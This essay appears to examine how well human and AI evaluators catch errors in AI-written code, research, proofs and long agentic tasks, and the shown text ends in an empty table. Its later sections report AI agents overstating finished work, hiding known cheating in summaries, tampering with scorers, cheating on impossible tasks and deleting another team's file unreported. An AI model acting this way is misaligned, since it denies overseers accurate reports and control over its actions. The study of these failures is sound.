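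Human review of agent-written code may be becoming more common in open-source projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to around 14 percent, about the same as for human-written ones. They also warn that such trends can reverse under different but equally reasonable definitions. About 40 percent of agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code appears to get more or less scrutiny than human code depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

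A 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that the strain is common. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* that 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

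The sponsor profits from the belief that human review can't keep up, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Other answers in the same survey show more clearly what "review" now means in practice. Eighty-two percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understand the intent of a change without following every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

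AI companies may have gone furthest in handing coding over to AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before any single piece of it becomes too difficult for experts. If so, more reviewers or more time would help for a while. Spending more would help less if evaluators could not understand the code even after reading it.

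### How missed defects add up

Even if a reviewer's detection rate stays the same, the reviewer is more likely to miss a defect in a longer change. Suppose code averages one serious defect per 1,000 lines, defects occur at random, and a reviewer has an independent 60 percent chance of catching each one. These figures are illustrative, though 60 percent is close to the better of the two results for the discount bug.

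A change of *L* lines then contains *L*/1,000 serious defects on average, of which the reviewer misses 40 percent. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − e^(−0.4 × *L*/1,000)

In a 500-line change, the reviewer misses 0.2 defects on average and has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one. In a 5,000-line change, the reviewer misses an average of 2 out of 5 defects, and the chance of missing at least one rises to 86 percent. To keep that chance at 18 percent for the larger change, the reviewer would have to catch 96 percent of the defects, missing only 0.2 on average.

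| Lines in the change | Serious defects on average | At least one missed, if reviewers catch 40% | If they catch 60% | If they catch 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95% | 86% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

In principle, more reviewers could achieve this. If each independently catches 60 percent of the defects, two together catch 84 percent and four catch just over 97 percent. But reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same defects, as happened with the graders who never opened the data files.

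Splitting the work into smaller pull requests doesn't help by itself. Ten changes of 500 lines have the same 86 percent chance of letting at least one defect through as a single change of 5,000. Smaller changes help if people review them more carefully, and the older research suggests people do. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61 by April 2026. Most changes there are still short enough to read, and the risk comes mainly from their number.

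During training, an evaluator usually scores a long task as a whole. Suppose that an agent earns a reward only if the reviewer finds no serious defect. About 74 percent of the 500-line changes would pass, and 18 percent of those would contain a serious defect that the reviewer missed. Fewer than 1 percent of the 5,000-line changes would have no serious defect, but 5 percent would pass, so 86 percent of the rewards for changes of that size would go to defective code. A model learns slowly from such rare rewards, so a developer would probably give partial credit for long programs. This would make rewards more frequent but wouldn't help the evaluator see the defects it misses.

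### Testing the assumptions

The independence assumption is reasonably accurate for simple bugs. If finding one planted bug did not affect the chance of finding the other, about 25 of the 106 participants in Fregnan and colleagues' study should have found both, and 26 did. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen two unrelated bugs in unconnected files.

Real defects often arise between files. For example, one file may store times in UTC while another reads them as local time, and each may look correct on its own. The number of pairs of files that could interact grows much faster than the number of files, from 45 pairs for 10 files to 4,950 for 100. Most pairs in a well-designed program don't interact, so the number of defects may not increase as fast. But if it grows even slightly faster than the number of lines, the calculation is too optimistic for large changes. It is also too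 optimistic if defects that span files are harder to catch, as the older experiments found.

AI-written code may also contain different defects from those programmers have learned to look for. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automatic analysis tools on more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk security flaws, such as passwords written directly into the program. Human code had more tangled logic and more mistakes in handling errors. The AI samples came from models that are now old, and the tools detect only recognizable patterns, which developers can screen for automatically. The study supports the view that human and AI code have different defects, but it doesn't establish that current models' defects are harder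 for people to see.

Simpler code could make review easier, but the greater concern is that AI code may look better than it is. A human programmer who misunderstands a task often leaves visible signs, such as clumsy names or an odd structure, and reviewers may use those signs to decide where to look closely. A model can write fluent, well-commented code based on the same misunderstanding. If training has also removed the defects that reviewers usually catch, their detection rate for the rest will be lower than the 60 percent in the example.

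Reviewers also tire, and they defer to others. The discount bug was much harder to find when it came after four other files, and a change of 5,000 lines might have a hundred files of that size. If fatigue lowered the detection rate to 40 percent, at least one defect would get through in 95 percent of such changes. The higher ratings for senior engineers' code show that people partly judge the author, and they may come to favor a model with a strong record in the same way. AI reviewers can also steer people's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones.

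People report being stricter with AI code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving it. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. These are stated intentions, and reviewers seem unlikely to act on them consistently while their load doubles.

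In the most favorable case, models make fewer mistakes. If serious defects fell from one per 1,000 lines to one per 10,000, the chance of missing at least one in a 5,000-line change would return to 18 percent with no improvement in review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) offers some support for this possibility. It compared merged pull requests and found that agents' changes introduced bugs less often than human ones at every stage of the projects it followed, though the difference was statistically significant at only one stage. However, reviewers had already filtered these changes, and the method traces bugs back from later fixes, so it cannot count defects that nobody has noticed. A lower defect rate would also not solve the training problem if developers responded by assigning programs ten times as long.

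### Which safeguards reach training in time

Software engineers have never relied on reviewers alone. They also design programs to limit the damage from mistakes, run automatic checks, and monitor the software after release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise even as people commented on far fewer changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. The other safeguards may have compensated, or human review may have been catching less than people assumed. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the damage had yet to appear.

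For evaluator error, what matters is whether a safeguard affects the score that the model receives.

**Types and other static checks** give results almost immediately. In many programming languages, an automatic checker rejects a program that, for example, passes a date where a price is required. Similar tools flag known security mistakes. A developer can run these checks on every attempt during training, and they check the last file as thoroughly as the first. They help little when the code is consistent but does the wrong thing.

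Tests also return a result in time, and they can catch defects that no reader would notice. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of short functions and found that AI reviewers detected between 0 and 100 percent of them, depending on how obscure the relevant business rule was. A test that states the rule can expose a violation that a reviewer who doesn't know the rule cannot see. If automatic checks caught 90 percent of serious defects and a reviewer caught 60 percent of the rest, the combined rate would reach the 96 percent needed for a 5,000-line change. In practice, the defects that automatic checks miss would be harder to catch than average, and METR's results show how much tests can leave out. The survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests that practitioners are aware of this, since they relied less on test coverage and more on working through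 the critical cases themselves when approving AI-written changes.

**Modular design** divides a program into parts that interact in a few defined ways, so that a reviewer can check one part without holding the rest in mind. It addresses the defects that people find hardest to find. But a test suite gives tidy code and tangled code the same score if they produce the same output, so modularity affects training only if the evaluator rewards it or the task requires it. Several of the faults that led METR's maintainers to reject working code were of this general kind. A model trained only on tests may therefore produce programs that become steadily harder for people to check.

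**Staged release and failures in use** reveal defects too late to affect the code's original score. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users first and withdraws it if something breaks. This protects the other users, but the evidence arrives days or months after the code was written, and most programs a model writes during training never have users. The company can still turn each failure into a test for the next model, or use it to find out which defects its reviewers tend to miss. Both require a record of the defects that got through, and only 22 percent of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organizations keep one.

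## How well experts judge AI-produced science and mathematics

Unlike code reviewers, who can run the program, reviewers of scientific papers can rarely repeat the research. In peer review, journals and conferences rely on a few specialists to read each manuscript and report its flaws. Developers who train models to do science need the same kind of judgments, but faster and in far larger numbers. Peer review's record on human papers is therefore a reasonable, though perhaps optimistic, starting point for forecasting how well experts will judge AI-produced research.

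### How much peer reviewers catch

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors. In a 1998 trial, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied pointed out an average of two weaknesses, and 16 percent pointed out none. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) later sent 607 of the journal's reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, and training them made little difference. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, but that can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

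Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021). NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of them.

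This inconsistency is hard on authors, but it may do less harm in training, because differences in taste are only noise if a model can't predict which committee will judge its work. The disagreement rate doesn't reflect flaws that both committees overlook.

### What 45 scientists thought of human and AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues therefore studied individual criticisms instead of verdicts. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original reviews the journals had published. Three AI agents, running on models since replaced by newer ones, read the pre-review manuscripts and wrote up to five criticisms of each. The agents could also open the supplementary files, figures and code.

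Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well-evidenced |
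|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the best human reviewer 48.2 percent, while the other two models did not differ significantly from the best human. The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones tended to be more important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's on 49 percent of papers, which is closer to parity than the combined scores are.

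The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers, since a human reviewer who lists every typo will have a lower share of important points. But Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for AI, and in a later benchmark GPT-5.4 was about as precise with a limit of 15 as with five.

The ratings are also uncertain. On the 27 papers that two scientists rated, they agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86 percent of the time. But because both judged most criticisms correct, chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement by the usual calculation. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance and gives a much more favorable result. The scientists agreed 60 percent of the time on significance, which they rated on three levels.

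None of these scores measures what a reviewer missed. A reviewer who makes one excellent point and overlooks ten serious flaws would score 100 percent. Overlap between reviewers is a better indicator of misses, and only 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. If one reviewer's list were a random sample of a paper's flaws, the share of that list that a second reviewer also found would estimate the share of all the flaws that the second reviewer finds. By that reasoning, each reviewer finds about a quarter of the flaws, the same rate as in Godlee's trial. Three independent reviewers would together find 59 percent (1 − 0.742³), and it would take eight to find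 90 percent.

Real reviews don't fit these assumptions exactly. Reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws, which raises the overlap, so the estimate overstates how much each reviewer catches. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, which lowers the overlap. Some criticisms are also matters of taste, so a second reviewer may have noticed the same thing and not minded. Still, an overlap this low would be hard to explain if each reviewer were seeing most of the flaws.

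AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than human reviewers' did. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3 percent for two humans. Part of this difference comes from the length of the lists of criticisms, because one shared point makes up a larger fraction of the possible pairs when both lists are short. But adding AI reviewers also had limited benefit. One AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together raised 46 percent. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised 61 percent.

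About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. The AI reviewers were especially useful for checking statistics and reading the submitted code. One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". In the research report example, such a reviewer would open the data files that the human grader ignored.

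The AI reviewers' most common fault was misjudging what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not releasing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, ordinarily keeps that material internal. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air quality paper for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction in an equation and seven lines of text. An author can quickly answer a false complaint like this one, but during training it would go unanswered and lower the reward for good work.

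Human researchers produced all 82 papers, so the study didn't test how well anyone reviews AI-written science. There is less evidence on that question. In *The Alien Space of Science*, experts comparing AI-written reports agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. A recent case from physics suggests that experts can also be wrong about questions with definite answers.

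Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju built from colleagues' unpublished results. Each problem takes a leading researcher about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched nearly 90 percent of the experts' answers. When Raju's team showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions. It had solved 49 of the 50 problems. If a developer had used the original answers as a training signal, the model would have lost reward for correct answers to roughly one problem in ten.

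The experts could recognize their mistakes once the model had pointed them out. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it returns comments on almost all of them. This is one physicist's impression, and OpenAI gives him a free subscription, but it is consistent with the older trials, in which reviewers missed most of the errors in the papers they read.

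### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a form that a computer can check. The computer rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the author or even read the argument.

Ordinary written proofs offer no such assurance. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at the ten research problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct. Experts had rejected another that OpenAI had been confident about and were still examining several more.

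Experts can still have much to check when an AI produces a formal proof, as they did with OpenAI's October 2026 proof about Yang–Mills theory. The proof established that a version of this theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object in four dimensions. The written account runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, did not need to check every line of the Lean proof, but on November 3 it was still comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones.

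Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) announced the result of that comparison on November 25 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean could not have detected the problem, because the weaker theorem was also true.

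A formal statement can have a much worse flaw than this. Suppose a theorem states that every "stable" solution of an equation has some useful property, but the formal definition of "stable" accidentally excludes every solution. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, but only because no solution meets the definition. If a developer rewarded a model for any impressively titled theorem that Lean accepted, the model could learn to write theorems like this.

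Developers can largely prevent this by writing the statement to be proved themselves before training. One careful check of the statement then covers thousands of attempts at the proof, whereas a human reviewer of ordinary papers must start again with each one. This works when people already know what they want proved, but it helps less when the model has to choose the definitions or decide what is worth proving, as a mathematician does.

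Even an accurate statement may differ from the question experts had in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Scientific American reports that this solved the Millennium Prize problem as written, but the method relies on a force acting on the fluid. Many experts had pictured the problem without one, and it is unclear whether the method extends to that case. In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a shape that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such shape, while the accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many.

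Lean also can't show who had an idea first, so a proof gets the same result whether or not it credits earlier work fairly. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026).

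Experts still have to judge whether a result matters. When OpenAI's AI found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, several experts consulted by the company said that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also reports their view that the result would have been less convincing if people hadn't cleaned up the AI's work. Machine checking therefore removes most errors in evaluating whether a proof is valid, but leaves mathematicians' less clear-cut judgments, such as whether a result matters, about as hard as before.

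### Will errors in AI research be harder to spot?

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Bowkis and colleagues argue that without one, reviewers of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, will miss errors more easily in AI-produced work than in human work. They give five reasons: training optimizes the work for human approval, AI makes unfamiliar mistakes, its outputs share the same faults, there will be much more research to check, and people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. These reasons also apply to other fields, to varying degrees.

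Training a model for reviewers' approval can lower the share of errors they catch even as slightly fewer errors get past them. Suppose that reviewers catch 80 percent of conspicuous errors and 10 percent of subtle ones, and that a hundred papers contain ten of each. The reviewers catch nine errors and miss 11. Training then removes nine of the ten conspicuous errors, because they lower the model's reward. Of the 11 errors left, reviewers catch about two and miss about nine, so their detection rate falls from 45 to 16 percent.

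Experts can therefore catch a smaller share of errors even as the research improves. The number of errors they miss rises only if training also makes subtle errors more common, for example by teaching an agent to skip an analysis that might fail. Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that this can happen, while Zhang's small coding models showed no sign of it. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so models differ from them in degree, but the difference could be large because a model may receive more scores in a day than a scientist does in a career.

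Unfamiliar mistakes seem a weaker reason for long-term concern. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that the test is for hidden goals. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. But once someone notices the mistake, a simple automatic check can prevent it in every later experiment. Unfamiliarity would remain a problem only if new models made new kinds of mistakes faster than reviewers learned about the old ones. Bowkis and colleagues also mention leaks that are harder to screen for, since models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from clues that people don't see.

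There is better evidence for shared faults. If ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared assumption is false and undermines all of them, the chance that they all fail together is at least 5 percent. Each paper could describe its own experiment accurately and pass review, and confidence in the overall conclusion would still be far too high.

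The overlap Kim and colleagues found among AI reviewers is direct evidence of this kind of similarity, though in criticisms rather than research results. The reviewers came from three companies, and copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike. Human researchers also share assumptions, through their training and the methods preferred in their field. A developer could reduce the problem by using several models and methods, but would find it hard to tell how independent they were.

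The volume of work is already straining review. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv announced a stopgap limit of two papers a month for each submitter in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Times Higher Education* (November 2026).

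The program committee of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may submit at most five papers, which become public under their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference's list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with roughly 800 for earlier editions, according to the committee. The video requirement makes authors do some of the checking that would otherwise fall to reviewers, though a video doesn't show that a proof is correct.

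As the number of papers grows, reviewers have less time for each one, although no particular error becomes harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues add that a safety assessment based on thousands of AI-written papers could contain complicated dependencies that nobody has time to trace. Some conferences now use AI to help with reviewing. Kim and colleagues report that AAAI, another large AI conference, used AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track in 2026. This relieves the shortage of reviewers, but it also means relying more on AI reviewers, which tend to notice the same things as each other.

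Arguments that people cannot follow are the most speculative of the five reasons, though mathematics offers some early signs of them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, looks for the wider theory behind one of OpenAI's proofs and admits "I have no idea" what it might be. Yuen spent about an hour questioning ChatGPT without much success and was disappointed by how the proof was written. Better writing might have solved part of the problem, but the proof may also have no simple idea that a person could grasp.

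A mathematical proof that people can't follow is inconvenient, but it need not lead to error, since they can understand a short theorem and let a computer check the proof. An argument that a future AI system will be safe has no short formal statement to check. If its central concepts are unfamiliar, reviewers may have to judge it by how persuasive it seems, and training an AI on their approval would make its arguments seem more persuasive.

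### Where experiments correct mistakes

Many sciences have progressed even though scientists have often believed false things for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, so reviewers didn't have to catch the mistake. This kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to confirm.

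Experiments are more useful for training when they produce results quickly. A chemist might test a model's proposed catalyst in a day, and the result can replace an expert's opinion as the reward. Evidence that takes 20 years comes too late for that, so even a science with an excellent record of finding the truth can be a poor source of training rewards.

Safety research has the further difficulty that researchers cannot safely give an advanced model the power to cause serious harm to find out whether it will behave well. Instead, they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. If they are too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight protocols can make up for the missing experiment, partly because the protocols have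 no good way to combine correlated evidence.

This argument applies less to the safety of current models. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in these models is often easy to catch, because the models describe their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers can also use each new model to check the predictions they made about it from the previous one. As long as failures are visible and do limited damage, safety researchers can learn from them much as other scientists do. They can't do this if a model hides its failures or if the first visible failure is a disaster.

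## How well overseers can grade long agentic tasks

An AI agent can now attempt an assignment that would take a skilled person days. It may write code, run experiments and draw conclusions from the results before anyone looks at the work. The evaluator then has to score the whole assignment, usually in far less time than a person would have needed to do it.

### Why length makes grading harder

Evaluators often read the agent's final summary instead of the full record of what it did, because the record can be very long. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could work with a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or roughly 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much.

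The agent also writes the summary, so it influences where the evaluator looks. Ryan Greenblatt gives a small example in his essay for Redwood Research. He had an agent use an existing script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing it had failed, but the agent told him the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. When he asked about it, the agent clearly knew that the script had failed. An evaluator who read only the summary would have given the agent full marks.

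Mistakes made early in a project can stay hidden until much later. Greenblatt also had agents write a set of questions meant to require linking several facts, but the questions in the first version stated one of the intermediate facts. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw at once. If nobody had asked, every later experiment with those questions would have measured the wrong thing, even if the agent had run each one perfectly. An evaluator could check the last 20 hours of such a project step by step and find nothing wrong. If the project then earned a high score, training would reinforce the early mistake along with the good work built on it.

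Long assignments also leave more room for misunderstanding about what counts as success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its collection of 170 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring contained errors. About a third of the collection needed repair or removal, even though specialists had prepared the tasks specifically for testing AI. Developers are unlikely to prepare every training task as carefully.

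More checking would help with all of these problems, but it costs more as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost a million dollars. Those attempts would only establish how long people take. Checking an agent's work by redoing it would cost a similar amount for every task.

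Even if checking takes only a tenth as long as doing the work, 1,000 hours of expert time is enough to grade 10,000 one-hour tasks but only about 370 tasks of 27 hours each. A developer who needs more grades can shorten the checks, which makes them less accurate, or have AI do more of the grading. The developer can also train on long tasks whose results a program can check.

### What time horizons show about grading

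To measure how quickly models are progressing to longer tasks, METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. On a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

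The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the time horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

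Difficulty also doesn't always rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling in length.

METR could measure a 27-hour time horizon because the tasks had checkable answers, so it could tell success from failure however long the work took. This evidence therefore does not show that evaluators are falling behind. Length does not make a task hard to grade if a reliable check covers everything that matters in the result. But measurements like METR's come from the long tasks on which evaluator error is likely to be smallest.

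Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness, but together they are better evidence of improvement than of competence. In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which also matters for training because developers use models as graders.

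Other comparisons also suggest that progress is slower on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on work that its employees assign than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures do not isolate the effect of checkability, because the comparison relies on an extrapolation and an employee's request may depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

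Training favors faking most on tasks where models often fail and evaluators often miss the failure. Long tasks that depend on judgment may have both problems.

### Work that only looks finished

Greenblatt worked mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving agents to run for long periods on difficult projects. He found that the agents oversold their work most on large tasks that a program couldn't easily check. In one such task, Opus 4.5 had to convert software to a style called async and let users interrupt it at various points. Async code can start one operation while waiting for another. Opus 4.5 wrote a reasonable plan and added new versions of most of the functions, but the software went on using the old ones. The agent didn't build the interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked had not changed.

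The agent described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. A rushed evaluator could easily have accepted that description, especially since the tests passed. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it hadn't.

Greenblatt also saw more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6. In one case, several agents had worked separately on improving a score, and he asked another agent to combine their methods and describe the differences. One method got its high score by obvious cheating. The agent combining them knew this and admitted it when asked, but had not clearly pointed it out. Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune the methods before he found out, though a close reading of its summary would have revealed the problem.

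Cheating was most common on very hard tasks without a clean automatic grader, especially when the cheat resembled a legitimate step. In security testing, for example, an agent may reasonably simulate one stage of an attack while working on another. Models sometimes claimed full success when their results were mostly simulated. Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of tasks with these features. Cheating also seemed to become more common as he applied more agent labor to a task, though large tasks may just offer more opportunities to cheat.

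His account relies on one person's experience, and it has other limits. He started using agents on tasks more prone to cheating around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't say with confidence that it cheats more than Opus 4.5. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. Colleagues told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less, and he expects far fewer problems when someone closely supervises an agent on ordinary programming. He never saw an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie, but he could describe only the failures he had noticed.

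Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, including 217 labeled as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a score. The reports are unverified, and a language model assigned the labels. The count can't be turned into a rate because the number of tasks those users gave to agents is unknown.

### How often agents cheat

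Controlled tests do measure how often models cheat, but they define cheating differently and put models under different amounts of pressure. Anthropic gives its models impossible tasks and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. According to Redwood Research, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on such tasks about 20 percent of the time even when the instructions clearly told it not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

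OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test, which the company built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave each model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether the model went beyond the target it had permission to work on. The test measures overreach more than false claims of success, since a model can overreach and report it honestly.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests agents on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file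 that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's submissions. The figure in the table comes from the first round, when that record was still empty.

| Test | Model and conditions | Rate |
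|---|---|---|
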